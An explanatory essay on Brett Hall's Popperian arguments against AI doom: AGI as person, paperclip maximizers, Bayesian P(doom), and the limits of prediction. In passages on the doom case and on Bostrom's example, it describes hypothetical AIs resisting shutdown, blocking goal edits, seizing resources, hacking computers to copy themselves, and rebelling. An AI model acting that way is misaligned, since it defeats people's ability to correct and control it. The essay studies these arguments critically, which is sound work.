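# Brett Hall's case against AI doom

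## Who is Brett Hall, and which ideas does he start from?

Brett Hall is an Australian science educator who hosts ToKCast, a podcast mostly about the physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher Karl Popper. He also criticizes AI doom, the view that artificial intelligence may well wipe out humanity or do something comparably bad. He argues on philosophical grounds that a true artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a person, that numerical probabilities of doom are meaningless, and that detailed forecasts of AI catastrophe are prophecy. By AGI, he and Deutsch mean a program that can create new explanations as people do. Many others use the term for AI that matches people across most tasks, and much of the disagreement comes from that difference.

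Hall is an expositor and not an AI researcher, and he credits Deutsch with many of the arguments he uses.

### Hall and ToKCast

In *The Farthest Reaches*, Hall lists undergraduate qualifications in physics, the philosophy of science, and science and mathematics teaching, and postgraduate ones in astronomy, mathematics and the teaching of English. He lives in Sydney and describes himself as a technical advisor and content creator. Christofer Lövgren, who interviewed him for the podcast *Do Explain*, adds in *The Primacy of People, with Brett Hall (1/2)* that Hall did projects in computational astrophysics for his master's degree, worked for a time as a security guard, did science communication for the University of New South Wales, and advised educational institutions, where he tried to make teaching less coercive. None of these jobs or degrees is in machine learning, which matters little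 for his arguments about what knowledge is or what a person is, but more for his claims about how particular AI systems work.

Hall was explaining Deutsch in writing well before he had a podcast. *Brett Hall's site of essays, media, and blog*, a reader's index by Jesse, dates several of his essays to mid-2014, including one arguing that evidence cannot support a theory. MetaFilter's *The Fundamental Power of Explanation* (2018) sent readers to his plain-language summary of a Deutsch paper on experimental tests.

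Hall's podcast, ToKCast, began on 18 December 2018. From the second episode he worked through David Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) in order, reading passages aloud and commenting on them. He then did the same for Deutsch's earlier book, *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), and by the middle of 2026, at episode 262, he was on the third part of chapter 13. He has also read from *The Science of Can and Can't* by Deutsch's colleague Chiara Marletto and, much more critically, from Steven Pinker's *Rationality*. Kagach's *The Beginning of Infinity Handbook*, a chapter-by-chapter guide to Deutsch's book, points readers to a playlist of Hall's lectures.

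Deutsch was the guest on episode 100 of ToKCast, released on 1 December 2021. The conversation lasts almost an hour and a half and covers testability, the nature of mind, undecidability, dark energy and UFOs, but AI does not appear in any of its headings.

Hall and the investor Naval Ravikant have interviewed Deutsch together in a series called the Deutsch Files, which Ravikant publishes under his first name. In *The Deutsch Files I*, Hall remarks that things have moved since their earlier talks, "especially the ChatGPT stuff". Deutsch replies that he uses the chatbot many times a day and that his view of AI and AGI is fundamentally unchanged. *The Deutsch Files IV* (2024) goes back to physics and the theory of knowledge. There Deutsch recalls that he came to the idea of a quantum computer because he wanted to test the many-worlds version of quantum theory, and the test he imagined needed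 a computer that obeyed quantum rules throughout.

Hall openly acknowledges that he draws on Deutsch. He presents *The Farthest Reaches* as pursuing a concept that Deutsch introduced, and in his notes to episode 111, on probability, he describes the episode as "a talk about a talk", referring to a lecture Deutsch gave in 2015. Towards the end of the episode he adds his own thoughts about risk. In his AI material, too, he often takes premises from Deutsch, who drew on Popper, and applies them to whichever warning is in the news.

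### Four ideas from Popper and Deutsch

According to critical rationalism, Popper's theory of knowledge, people form theories by guessing and then look for errors in their guesses. They do not derive theories from observations, and no number of observations makes a theory true or even probable. Deutsch reminded Hall and Naval of a lecture in which Popper told his audience "Observe" and then waited. Nobody can start observing without a problem or expectation that determines what is worth looking at, so the guess has to come first.

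On this account, evidence still has a role, which is to rule theories out. Hall writes that it counts for a theory only when it rules out every rival. But people can usually rescue a theory from evidence against it. When Uranus strayed from the orbit predicted by Newton's laws, astronomers kept the laws, guessed that there was an unseen planet, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, they guessed that there was another planet, Vulcan, but it didn't exist, and the orbit was only explained by Einstein's theory of gravity. The two guesses looked much alike when they were made, so critics need some way to tell a legitimate repair from an evasion. Deutsch adds to Popper's ideas on this point. Hall turned to the question of why testable theories aren't enough straight after the introduction to episode 100.

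Deutsch's answer is that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that it stops working if its details are changed. His standard example is the seasons. In the Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves each year while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. The myth is testable, since it implies that winter falls everywhere at once, which is false. But a Greek who heard about summer in Australia could easily have saved the myth by saying that Demeter chills only the lands around her. A different god with a different grievance would also have explained winter equally well. The real explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for half the year. This implies that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons, and no one can alter the tilt without ruining the explanation.

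The criterion is useful in a case like that, where one explanation is easy to vary and the other is hard to vary. It is less clear how much it helps in choosing between two serious theories, because nobody has a scale for how hard an explanation is to vary. *The Structural Problems in David Deutsch's Framework and Brett Hall's Defense* makes this complaint against both men, arguing that such a flexible standard lets its defenders evade objections. The same essay grants that Hall found a real fault in the biologist Michael Levin's term "persuadability", which excludes nothing if it covers both mending a clock and convincing a colleague of a theorem. The criterion seems good at exposing ideas that would fit any facts, but weak at ranking the ideas that pass that test.

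The third idea comes from computer science and is by far the least controversial. In 1936 Alan Turing described a single machine that can carry out any computation any other machine can, given the right program and enough time and memory. This is why a phone can be a calculator, a chess opponent or a map without being rewired. Deutsch went further and argued that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, including whatever goes on in a brain. Hall therefore accepts that a machine could in principle do anything a human mind does, and he doesn't doubt that AGI is possible. But universality only concerns what a machine can compute eventually. An old desktop and a modern data center are both universal, though the desktop may need centuries to do what the data center does in hours.

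Deutsch builds on this with the idea that matters most to Hall, the universal explainer. This is an entity that can, given time and memory, create any explanation that can be created, and Deutsch defines a person as exactly that. When the physicist Charles Bédard asked Hall for the most profound insight in *The Beginning of Infinity*, Hall named this definition of a person. Fourmilab's review of the book explains the idea in terms of the first one, saying that people can in principle explain everything, by persisting with conjecture and criticism or by building the tools they need. Hall has raised with Deutsch Richard Dawkins's objection that brains which evolved on the savannah may be unable to grasp some truths about the very small or the very large. Deutsch told Hall and Naval that if this were right, understanding would have stopped long ago, especially in mathematics. That is suggestive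 but not a proof, because past successes don't rule out a limit further on, and Popperians in particular should be slow to infer the future from them. The stronger argument rests on computation, and Hall also concludes from it that a true AGI would be a person.

The last of the four ideas is what Deutsch calls the principle of optimism. ToKCast quotes his statement of it: "All evils are caused by insufficient knowledge." Smallpox, for example, killed people until they learned how to stop it. The reasoning is that if the laws of physics do not forbid something, only a lack of knowledge prevents people from achieving it. Hall concludes that any evil, like any puzzle in physics, has a solution that people can find if they try.

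This principle doesn't predict that things will turn out well, because a problem can have a solution that nobody finds in time. Smallpox had a solution throughout the centuries in which it killed people. Someone who fears AI can accept the principle and still be afraid, because not knowing how to make a powerful AI safe is itself insufficient knowledge. Deutsch is more confident than the principle requires. He told Hall and Naval that he cannot take seriously any threat to civilization from outside, and he included AIs and AGIs among those threats, along with dictators and terrorists. The only threat he accepted could be existential was that the civilization of the Enlightenment might make bad enough mistakes. He had in mind ideologies that hate that civilization. But a badly built AI would be a mistake too, and that seems to be what the people who warn about AI are describing.

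### The argument Hall opposes

The strongest short version of the case for doom has three steps. The case does not require machines to be evil, conscious, or creative in Deutsch's sense.

AI may become far more capable than people at planning, research, persuasion and the other things that have put humans in charge of the planet. Nothing in physics limits intelligence to the level of the human brain. The brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about twenty watts, and no one can copy it, but a program has none of these limits.

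Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, a claim the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. Making a chess engine stronger does not make it care whether its opponent enjoys the game. Similarly, a much more capable system might understand what its makers wanted and still pursue something else.

Whatever its goal, a system will usually do better with more money, computing power and influence, and will usually fail if someone turns it off. Stuart Russell's well-known example is a robot that has to fetch the coffee, which gives it a reason to stay switched on even if nobody gave it a fear of death. So a very capable system with slightly wrong goals would end up competing with people for resources and resisting their attempts to correct it.

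The weak point is between the second step and the third. Orthogonality is a claim about which minds are possible, so it leaves open which minds developers will actually build. To get from "could have bad goals" to "will", the argument needs a further premise, that current methods do not reliably give an AI the goals its makers intend. People who expect doom usually defend that premise separately. Liron Shapira, who has had Hall as a guest on his show *Doom Debates*, does so in *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity* (Shapira, 2026). Debating a line of challengers in Berkeley in June 2026, he defended three claims: that "godlike" artificial superintelligence is coming soon, that people will fail to align the first such systems, and that even aligned ones would lead to a lethal equilibrium. The first claim adds a timeline to the standard argument, and the third goes well beyond it.

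Prominent people in AI share these worries. *Superintelligence FAQ* quotes Shane Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind, calling superintelligent AI "the number one risk for this century", and Russell, a computer science professor at Berkeley, warning of "species-ending problems". Hall would say that a list of eminent people is no argument, and Popper would agree, but it does show that people who build and study these systems find the reasoning hard to dismiss.

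### Hall's main AI material, by date

AI was a side topic in Hall's early work, covered because Deutsch has a chapter on it. Since 2025, Hall has devoted whole runs of episodes to AI, mostly in reply to particular warnings.

- From December 2018: early in the first series, Hall spends episodes 11 and 12 on Deutsch's chapter "Artificial Creativity", and episode 15 on free will and artificial intelligence.
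- 14 March 2023: Hall, in *ToKCast*, episode 179, responds to a question about Sam Harris's podcast with Russell and the AI critic Gary Marcus, "The Trouble with AI".
- 12 September 2023: in episode 198 Hall takes on Bayesianism, the family of ideas behind numerical probabilities of doom.
- 30 November 2023: he interviews Marletto for episode 200, with a segment headed "The AI Apocalypse?"
- 21 May 2024: episode 207 is on how knowledge grows, and on prediction, prophecy and the urge to know the future.
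- Between April and September 2025: Hall gives five episodes, 237 to 241, to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and may end in human extinction. In episode 244 he denies that deep learning is "inductive".
- Between September and November 2025: episode 248, "AI and Philosophy of Science", is a long version of a conference talk and a supplement to his *Doom Debates* interview.
- 12 November 2025: Hall releases the audiobook of *The Farthest Reaches*, which runs to more than four hours. The chapter on AI takes about twelve minutes.
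- November or December 2025: episode 251, "OK Doomer!", reproduces a talk to trainee surgeons in Sydney and sums up many of his recent points about AI and pessimism.
- Early 2026: in episode 255 he examines three technical papers and asks whether they explain how large language models work.

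## Why does Hall think a true AGI would be a person and not an alien optimizer?

Hall thinks a true AGI would be a person because, as he and Deutsch use the words, the ability that makes a program general is the same one that makes a human a person. He told Deutsch and Naval that being a universal explainer has "to do with creativity and also to do with disobedience". A physicist who improves on general relativity must first reject some part of it. A program that could reject part of a theory in physics could presumably also reject some of its own instructions.

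People who warn about AI usually imagine an optimizer, a system that selects actions to maximize a fixed goal. Hall rejects this picture with a six-step argument that he takes mostly from Deutsch.

1. Brains are physical objects, and a computer can in principle do whatever a physical object does. The subtitle of Deutsch's essay *Creative blocks* begins: "The very laws of physics imply that artificial intelligence must be possible."
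2. The ability to create explanations is all-or-nothing, so no higher kind of mind exists above people. When Hall asked whether personhood might come in levels, Deutsch told him and Naval that he didn't think so "in any serious sense".
3. An AGI could exceed people only in speed and memory, and people can add both to themselves.
4. A mind that can criticize any idea can criticize its own goals, so a general intelligence that could never question making paperclips is a contradiction. Hall's version is about disobedience. If OpenAI's programmers produced a chatbot that refused to chat, he said, it might well be an AGI, and they would throw it in the bin as a failed program.
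5. Moral knowledge is objective and grows along with other knowledge.
6. An AGI should therefore have the rights of a person, and coercing it is what would make it an enemy.

The argument can change minds. *Why I No Longer Find Rationalist AI Safety Arguments* is by someone who believed for about a decade that AI was humanity's greatest threat, until Deutsch's work on universality and creativity persuaded them otherwise. They came across Hall later.

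### Can people explain everything?

Almost everyone who warns about AI accepts that a computer could in principle do what a brain does. The disagreement starts with explanation. Deutsch told Naval that explanatory universality "rests on Turing universality and that rests on physics". If someone built a superintelligence, he argued, people could translate its thinking into elementary computations and then translate those back into explanations. Turing's result guarantees that the first translation is possible, but not that anyone would understand the output of the second.

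*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* illustrates the gap with its author as a child. In kindergarten he knew enough arithmetic to learn the symbol-shuffling of Boolean logic, so he could have performed any computation. But he wouldn't have known why he was doing any of it, and he couldn't have worked out again any piece he forgot. A Deutschian could answer that the child was already able to understand and only lacked knowledge, which he later acquired. That seems right about the child, but the argument now relies on what children go on to learn and no longer on Turing's theorem.

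Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a mostly sympathetic essay, sets out two of Deutsch's other arguments. The first is that calling something unknowable explains no more than appealing to Zeus does. The second is that no barrier to understanding could stay in one place, because things beyond it would affect things on this side. If relativity were beyond human understanding, for example, people couldn't understand falling apples either, since relativity governs apples too.

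The second argument seems too strong. People knew a great deal about falling apples before Einstein, and they used Newton's slightly wrong theory to predict eclipses and aim artillery. A species could perhaps have good approximations forever without being able to reach the deeper theory. It might never notice, because it couldn't identify the ideas it was unable to have.

Conjectures and Refutations' *Notes on “Superintelligence” by Nick Bostrom* (2016) makes a different argument against Bostrom's 2014 book. The argument is that if a qualitatively different intelligence were possible, science and critical discussion wouldn't be universal ways of finding truth, and Bostrom's discussion, which relies on both, would be pointless. But a method can work on many problems without working on all of them, and whether AI is dangerous may be one that it works on.

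So the universality of explanation is a conjecture, which Hall and Deutsch can accept because they think all knowledge is conjecture. In 2024, Hall complained about a journalist who attributed to Deutsch the claim that Popper proves AI can't be superintelligent. In *The Deutsch Files III* (Naval 2024), Deutsch replies that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of AGI. That is a fair answer to the journalist, but it applies equally to the claim that an AGI would have to be a person.

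Differences between people are a harder problem. In *David Deutsch*, an interview for his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel brought up the more than a fifth of American adults who scored at the bottom level of a national literacy survey and couldn't find the expiry date on a driver's license. He asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said that, brain damage aside, the difference is software, meaning the ideas and interests a person has built up. He gave the example of Hall, who has often said he would like to speak Mandarin. Deutsch said nothing in Hall's hardware prevents it, but Hall will never want it enough to learn it.

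Patel replied that identical twins adopted by different families have IQ scores that correlate at about 0.8, roughly the same as one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch answered that correlations are everywhere and that the twins might share some unidentified trait that leads adults to treat them alike. Patel found it odd that researchers couldn't find the trait when parents responded to it so reliably. Deutsch thought parents might respond to a thousand traits without being aware of them.

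This is a bad explanation by Deutsch's own standard. The unknown trait could be almost anything and still fit the data, so the explanation is about as easy to vary as Demeter's grief. His answer supports the complaint that such a flexible test lets its defenders evade objections. Still, the twin data don't refute universality, because two people might both be able to reach any explanation eventually, even if one were ten times faster.

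Patel also asked about a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle, having never seen another cat do it. That looks like a guess followed by a test. If cats have a little creativity, something else might have more than we do. Deutsch attributed the cat's success to an inborn program good enough to work in unfamiliar places. He compared it to a wolf chasing a rabbit through a pattern of trees it has never seen, where another wolf would do the same thing. He thinks telling a story about a wolf is different in kind, and he may be right. But a sharp line between wolves and people doesn't rule out a further line above people.

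### Speed, memory and copies

Even if Deutsch is right that any mind that can explain anything at all can explain everything, an AGI could still think much faster than a person. Deutsch told Patel that if someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) objects more generally that Deutsch confuses what a system can do in theory with how well it performs.

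The objection matters because Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* covers faster minds and large groups of minds working together, as well as minds of higher quality. Deutsch's argument rules out at most the last of these. A mind with ordinary human abilities that ran a million times faster would do a thousand years of thinking in about nine hours.

Deutsch gave an example when he told Hall and Naval that early humans might conceivably have thought so slowly that they needed a day to work out a simple improvement to a trap for saber-toothed tigers. He doubts such people existed, but he counts them as people, and so as universal explainers. They would still have lost any serious conflict with us.

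Brain upgrades only help if people get them in time. The owner of a data center can make a program faster today by buying more chips, but nobody can yet do that for a brain. In his answer to Patel, Deutsch gives no reason to expect upgrades for brains and programs to arrive together.

When Naval asked what would happen if someone copied a mind a billion times, Deutsch said that people exaggerate both the problem and the opportunity. Two copies on one computer each get half the memory and half the processor time, and if a copy moves to another computer, somebody has to buy that computer. He said there are billions of computers but not sextillions, so the number of AGIs would grow without exploding.

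Later in the same conversation Deutsch guessed that an AGI wouldn't need enormous computing power. He said he could write one for the computer he already owns, if he knew how. This doesn't fit well with the earlier reassurance about copying. If an ordinary computer is enough, the billions of machines that already exist could each run a copy. An AGI that respected property would have to earn the money for them, but otherwise it could break into them. The reassurance therefore depends on the AGI already having decent morals.

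### The paperclip maximizer

Bostrom imagines an AI that runs a factory and whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It becomes far more capable than its makers and turns first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so his definition doesn't specify the ends.

The machine in this story is intelligent. *Varieties of Doom* quotes Bostrom's sentence "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant" in a dispute about what he meant. Bostrom adds that the AI would care what its makers meant only as far as caring helped it reach its goal. If an engineer tells the machine that a world with people in it is better than a world of paperclips, it understands the argument, works out that acting on it would mean fewer paperclips, and carries on. It also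 stops the engineer from editing its goal, because a future version with a different goal would make fewer paperclips.

On the view Hall takes from Deutsch, the conversation with the engineer could go differently. To outwit humanity, the machine has to create new explanations of factories, engineers and itself, so it can also ask why anyone would want paperclips and what problem a universe full of them would solve. In *Creative blocks*, Deutsch mentions Bostrom's example and describes the idea that the universe should become paperclips as a theory an AGI might come to hold. An AGI that held this theory could also drop it. Hall's notes to his piece on creativity and consciousness refer to a related idea, that we have thoughts but are not identical to any particular thought or set of thoughts. If that is also true of goals, a person can examine any of their goals.

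Hall and Deutsch think a general intelligence can criticize its final goal as it can any other idea. Bostrom disagrees, because he thinks the machine judges everything else by that goal and has no further standard for judging the goal itself.

Criticism does seem to need some standard, though. People usually give up an ambition because it conflicts with something else they care about, such as their family or the truth. A pure paperclip maximizer cares only about paperclips, so it could examine its goal very carefully and still find nothing wrong with it.

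Deutsch's best material for a reply is his claim that nobody can define creativity. He told Naval that if someone did define it, a program that met the definition could never produce anything outside the system it set up. A program confined to the basic postulates of arithmetic could never come up with Gödel's theorem, because Gödel had to step outside that system and explain it. So perhaps a mind that judged every idea only by how many paperclips it would yield would be too confined to create the explanations it needed to take over the world. That might be true, but the dispute is about what a mind wants, and the Gödel example only covers what it can think of. A mathematician can step outside any formal system while being motivated only by prize money.

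Even if Hall is right that an AGI could revise its goals, it could revise them in either direction. The philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen also argue that an AGI would be free to reject the values its makers gave it. They conclude that aligning it with human values is impossible, and Blackman, in *Existentialist Risk*, presents this as a danger. An AGI brought up on kindness could abandon kindness. Deutsch doesn't deny it, since he told Patel that an AGI would be capable of "being good and evil and all that". And a machine that could get over paperclips one day might still do terrible damage before then. (A reader whose comment appears in The Deep Dish's *AI Doom Highlights* adds that a system only has to behave as if it had goals, whether or not they are its own.)

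### Would a mind that learns more become better?

If an AGI can revise its values, Hall needs a reason to expect the revisions to be improvements. Deutsch offers one in *The Beginning of Infinity*. He guesses that no true explanation is entirely disconnected from any other, so good values go with true theories about the world and bad values with false ones. His example is a nineteenth-century American slave who writes a best-selling book. The book wouldn't logically refute the claim that Providence intended Black people to be slaves, but it would ruin the explanation that led many people to accept it. An AGI that kept learning about people should find it increasingly hard to defend treating them as raw material. Conjectures and Refutations criticizes Bostrom for leaving this out and ignoring how moral philosophy might help people cooperate with AIs.

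The obvious counterexamples are people such as Hitler and Stalin, who were universal explainers by Deutsch's definition and had access to all the moral philosophy they could want. Fallible Pieces applies Deutsch's claim that insufficient knowledge causes all evils to both men. It asks whether the war might have been prevented if Hitler had had a nicer day on his way out of an art school audition, and answers "Perhaps." The essay also asks what would happen if ISIS learned how to build nuclear weapons. A Deutschian can reply that such people have plenty of technical knowledge but too little moral knowledge, and that regimes which suppress criticism make mistakes they can't correct. Deutsch told Hall and Naval that his mother, a Holocaust survivor, had been sure the Allies would win from the day Britain and France declared war. The Allies did win, but tens of millions of people died first.

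Knowing what is right also doesn't guarantee doing it. Plenty of people agree that eating meat is wrong and still eat it. An AGI might discover that killing people is wrong, know it as firmly as it knows that seven is prime, and be no more motivated by one fact than the other. Deutsch has a partial answer. He takes moral philosophy to be about what to do next, so on his view, someone who really accepts a moral theory has already accepted a reason to act on it. But an AGI that didn't care about people might then never accept the theory, however good the arguments were.

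According to the show notes to *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*, Deutsch believes that AGIs will pose no greater risk than humans. That is only mildly reassuring given Hitler and Stalin, and it may still be too optimistic. Human tyrants die, and they need soldiers, clerks and train drivers to go along with them, whereas an AGI that could copy itself might not need anyone's cooperation.

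### Rights and coercion

If an AGI is a person, controlling it could amount to slavery. Deutsch told Naval that an AGI would have to own the computer it runs on, because "it's a slave if it doesn't even own its own body". He compared AGIs with children, who also start with universal minds and have to join an existing culture. He thinks schools are designed to produce obedience and to copy existing theories into pupils, which works against the creativity children use to learn. A company that trained an AGI to obey would be making the same mistake. Hall's remark about the chatbot in the bin suggests that such a company might also throw away any program that showed signs of being a person. Deutsch responded by asking how anyone could test it.

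People outside Deutsch's circle have the same worry. A speaker in The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?* says that something you steer but that can't steer you is a tool if it's a machine and a slave if it's a being. In April 2021, the economist Tyler Cowen and Deutsch discussed the potential for an AI slave rebellion. Many people would consider the AGI's grievance in such a rebellion just.

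The moral half of this argument is convincing if the AGI is a person, but the prediction that coercion is what would turn it into an enemy is much weaker. Some people become criminals even though everyone treated them well. Deutsch himself pointed out to Hall and Naval that coercion doesn't affect everyone the same way, and that Mozart kept getting better at music despite a horrible childhood. If treatment doesn't determine how people turn out, freedom can't guarantee a friendly AGI. Societies that respect rights also have police and courts, and they don't let strangers into weapons laboratories just because they are people. So someone could accept that AGIs have rights and still want strict limits on what a new one can access.

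Deutsch hopes that the first AGIs will join the culture of the Enlightenment and improve it. He expects that "with a bit of goodwill" people can adapt the institutions of property and politics to include them, much as they already give human rights to children and to immigrants who can't yet vote. He concedes that one person, one vote would have to change. If every copy of an AGI had a vote, the AGI could win an election by buying enough computers.

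## Why does Hall reject probabilities of doom?

For two reasons, Hall thinks a P(doom), a person's stated probability of AI doom, is meaningless. He thinks people misuse probability when they assign it to theories or to one-off events such as the end of the world. He also thinks nobody can foresee a future that depends on discoveries people have not yet made.

### Four things called Bayesianism

People who state a P(doom) usually think of themselves as Bayesians. In September 2023, Hall devoted episode 198 of ToKCast, *Bayesianism*, to distinguishing four "species" of the idea.

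- Bayes' theorem is a formula for revising a probability when new information comes in. Hall accepts it. He told Naval (2021), in *The Beginning of Infinity, Part 2*, that it is "a perfectly acceptable statistical formula".
- Bayesian statistics applies the formula to data, for instance to estimate from a trial how well a drug works. Hall accepts this as well, since he says people use the formula all the time in legitimate ways.
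- Bayesian reasoning extends the habit to thinking in general. A person holds a theory with, say, 70% confidence and moves the figure up or down as evidence arrives. Hall denies that this can produce new theories. At best, he told Naval, it can show you that you are more confident in one theory than in another.
- Bayesian epistemology turns the habit into an account of rational belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes its central idea as belief that comes in different strengths, and Bayesians hold that those strengths should obey the rules of probability. Hall rejects this one outright, and in his episode notes he puts the word "Epistemology" in quotation marks.

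With H for a hypothesis and E for new evidence, the theorem is:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

P(H) is the prior, the probability of H before considering the evidence E. P(H | E) is the probability of H after considering E, and P(E | H) is the probability of E if H is true.

Suppose 1% of people have a disease. A test catches 90% of those who have it, but also comes back positive for 9% of those who don't. Out of 10,000 people, 100 are ill, and 90 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy people, 891 test positive too. So someone with a positive result has about a 9% chance of being ill (90 out of 981), far lower than most people would guess. Doctors can measure every number in this calculation by counting patients.

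Suppose some piece of evidence is three times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. Someone who started at 1% should move to about 3%, and someone who started at 50% should move to 75%. Both calculations are correct, but neither person can use a frequency to check which starting point was right, because there is no collection of earlier planets on which people built advanced AI. The factor of three is also a guess.

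Bayesians usually answer that the starting point matters less as evidence accumulates. Six independent pieces of evidence of that strength would take the first person from 1% to 88%. This holds only if both people agree on how strong each piece is, and people who disagree about AI mostly disagree about that too. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith asks what the prior probability of a hypothesis could possibly measure. Richard Carrier, a Bayesian, replies that every theory of knowledge has this problem and that it's no harder for Bayesians to solve. He has a point, because Popperians also have to judge which explanations deserve attention, and they have no scale for it either.

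Hall's complaint goes beyond priors. His favorite example is Newton's theory of gravity. Before 1919, he told Naval, every experiment agreed with Newton, so a Bayesian would have been most confident in the theory on the day before astronomers refuted it. The history isn't quite right, since astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't fit the theory. A Bayesian can also say that the confidence was mostly well placed, because Newton's predictions were nearly always right. But that is confidence in the predictions, and the theory was still false as an account of what gravity is.

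Deutsch has a more technical objection. He told Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, that Popper and David Miller proved in the 1980s that evidence lowers the probability of whatever part of a theory goes beyond it. For example, the theory might be that a die landed on six, and the evidence that it landed on an even number. The evidence raises the probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/3. Popper and Miller take the part that goes beyond the evidence to be "if it's even, it's a six". Before the evidence, that statement is true for four of the six faces, because any odd number makes it true by default. Once we know the number is even, it's true for only one of the three remaining faces, so its probability falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

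The mathematics is correct, and the same thing happens with any theory and any evidence, except in extreme cases where the probability doesn't change. But it's doubtful whether that strange conditional is what a theory adds to its evidence. The conditional became less probable only because the evidence ruled out the cases where it was true by default. Deutsch told Walker that he and a colleague had spent several years trying to explain the result more clearly and hadn't yet succeeded.

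### Physics without probability

In episode 111, from April 2022, Hall retells Deutsch's lecture "Physics without Probability", in which Deutsch concludes that, according to known physics, probability has no place in the real world. In his notes for ToKCast, Hall allows that probability may work well as a tool, just as a builder can assume the ground is flat although the Earth is curved.

Deutsch (2015) gives the fullest written version of the argument in *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*. He starts from Hugh Everett's version of quantum theory, in which every possible result of an experiment happens somewhere in a multiverse. The theory's equations are deterministic.

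Deutsch then argues that a theory which did contain randomness would imply nothing about what happens. A fair coin can land heads a thousand times in a row. We can't define the probability of heads as its frequency in an endless run of tosses, because endless runs don't occur, and calling a run "typical" already assumes probability. To test such a theory, scientists have to add a rule that they should treat results as a problem if they differ too much from the stated probabilities. But no fact about nature follows from a rule about how scientists should behave.

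Deutsch says we can explain why calculations about dice work so well. Human muscles and nerves aren't precise enough to control how dice land, so players can safely treat the results as random. Where nobody has an explanation like that, he thinks the numbers have no basis. He adds that random numbers can't model ignorance. We don't know what each molecule in a flame is doing, but we expect the flame to warm us because of what we do know about hot gas.

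Some people who know Deutsch's work well are unconvinced. In The Theory of Anything's *The Deutsch Slot Machine*, the host, Bruce, works through the lecture's mathematics and concludes that Deutsch's own reasoning seems to imply that probability is nothing like a flat-Earth approximation.

Even if Deutsch is right about physics, this may not undermine Bayesianism. Many Bayesians never thought nature was fundamentally random, and Shapira, who defends Bayesianism, sees no value in treating it that way. A comment on *David Deutsch on How to Think About the Future* describes probability as "simply what happens when you reason from incomplete information", which would apply to people as much as to dice.

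Hall told Naval (2021), in *The Beginning of Infinity, Part 1*, that "all probability is actually subjective" and that you are uncertain about a die because you yourself don't know how it will land. Deutsch, however, told Walker that it was "a terrible mistake" to treat probability as an attribute of how we think about a pack of cards. If Hall is right, a P(doom) is the same kind of thing as the probability of rolling a six, but based on much less knowledge.

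The multiverse causes a further difficulty. Deutsch told Cowen that the proportion of the multiverse in which something happens plays the same role in decisions as probability does in a theory with randomness. The proportion of futures in which AI kills everyone might then be a real quantity, though nobody knows how to calculate it. If so, a P(doom) could still be seriously criticised as a wild guess, but not as a meaningless number.

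Hall has also multiplied invented probabilities himself. To argue that we may be alone in the universe, he asked Naval to imagine 100 independent evolutionary steps between bacteria and people, each with a 1 in 10 chance. The chance of all 100 happening is then 1 in 10^100, and there are far fewer than 10^100 planets. He called the hypothesis uncertain and said he had chosen generous figures. But the 1 in 10 figure isn't based on an observed frequency either, and someone with a P(doom) could offer the same defense.

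### Can anyone predict what people will discover?

Hall's other reason comes from Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), and it doesn't depend on any view about probability.

1. What people know strongly affects the course of history.
2. Nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow, because then they would already have discovered it.
3. So nobody can predict how knowledge will grow.
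4. So nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on new knowledge.

Deutsch's example is someone in 1900 trying to forecast how people would produce energy. Radioactivity was a recent discovery and nobody knew it could be a source of power, so the forecast couldn't have included nuclear energy. If a magician had told the forecaster about it anyway, the forecaster might have concluded that people would soon burn much less coal and that the planet wouldn't warm. Deutsch told Walker that this forecast would have been wrong too, because nobody in 1900 could have known that an environmental movement would turn people against nuclear power.

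Hall applies the argument to technology in general. He told Naval that uranium lay in the ground doing nothing for almost all of Earth's history, until people learned to make bombs and reactors from it. He says the laws of physics alone can't explain Manhattan, because any explanation has to include what people know and choose. Naval concluded that doomsayers can't foresee what people will invent to save themselves. Hall returned to the subject in episode 195, which opens with a segment headed "Predictions are not always possible", and in episode 207, where he suggests that the urge to know the future sometimes divides pessimists from optimists.

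Step 2 is true, but it applies only to the content of a discovery. People can often expect a problem to be solved without knowing the solution. When President Kennedy committed the United States in 1961 to landing someone on the Moon within the decade, engineers hadn't yet designed the lander, but it was reasonable to think they would. Chip makers planned for decades around Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, before anyone knew how to make the later chips. So step 3 is too strong as it stands. A forecaster could extend a trend in what AI systems can do without knowing which new methods will keep it going.

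Trends do stop. Walker suggested to Deutsch that people who had recently gained electricity, telephones and flight extrapolated to flying cars within a few decades. Hall could fairly ask for an explanation of why a trend in AI should continue. For Deutsch, a legitimate prediction differs from prophecy because it follows from a good explanation, though it may still turn out to be wrong.

But by that standard a warning about AI isn't automatically a prophecy. Deutsch spoke warmly to Walker about a book that predicted the Soviet Union would collapse by about 1984, and defended it because it gave explanatory arguments for why the system couldn't last. Someone who explains why current training methods will produce AIs with dangerous goals is attempting the same thing. The explanation may be bad, but a critic has to find the fault in it, not just point out that the future is unknown.

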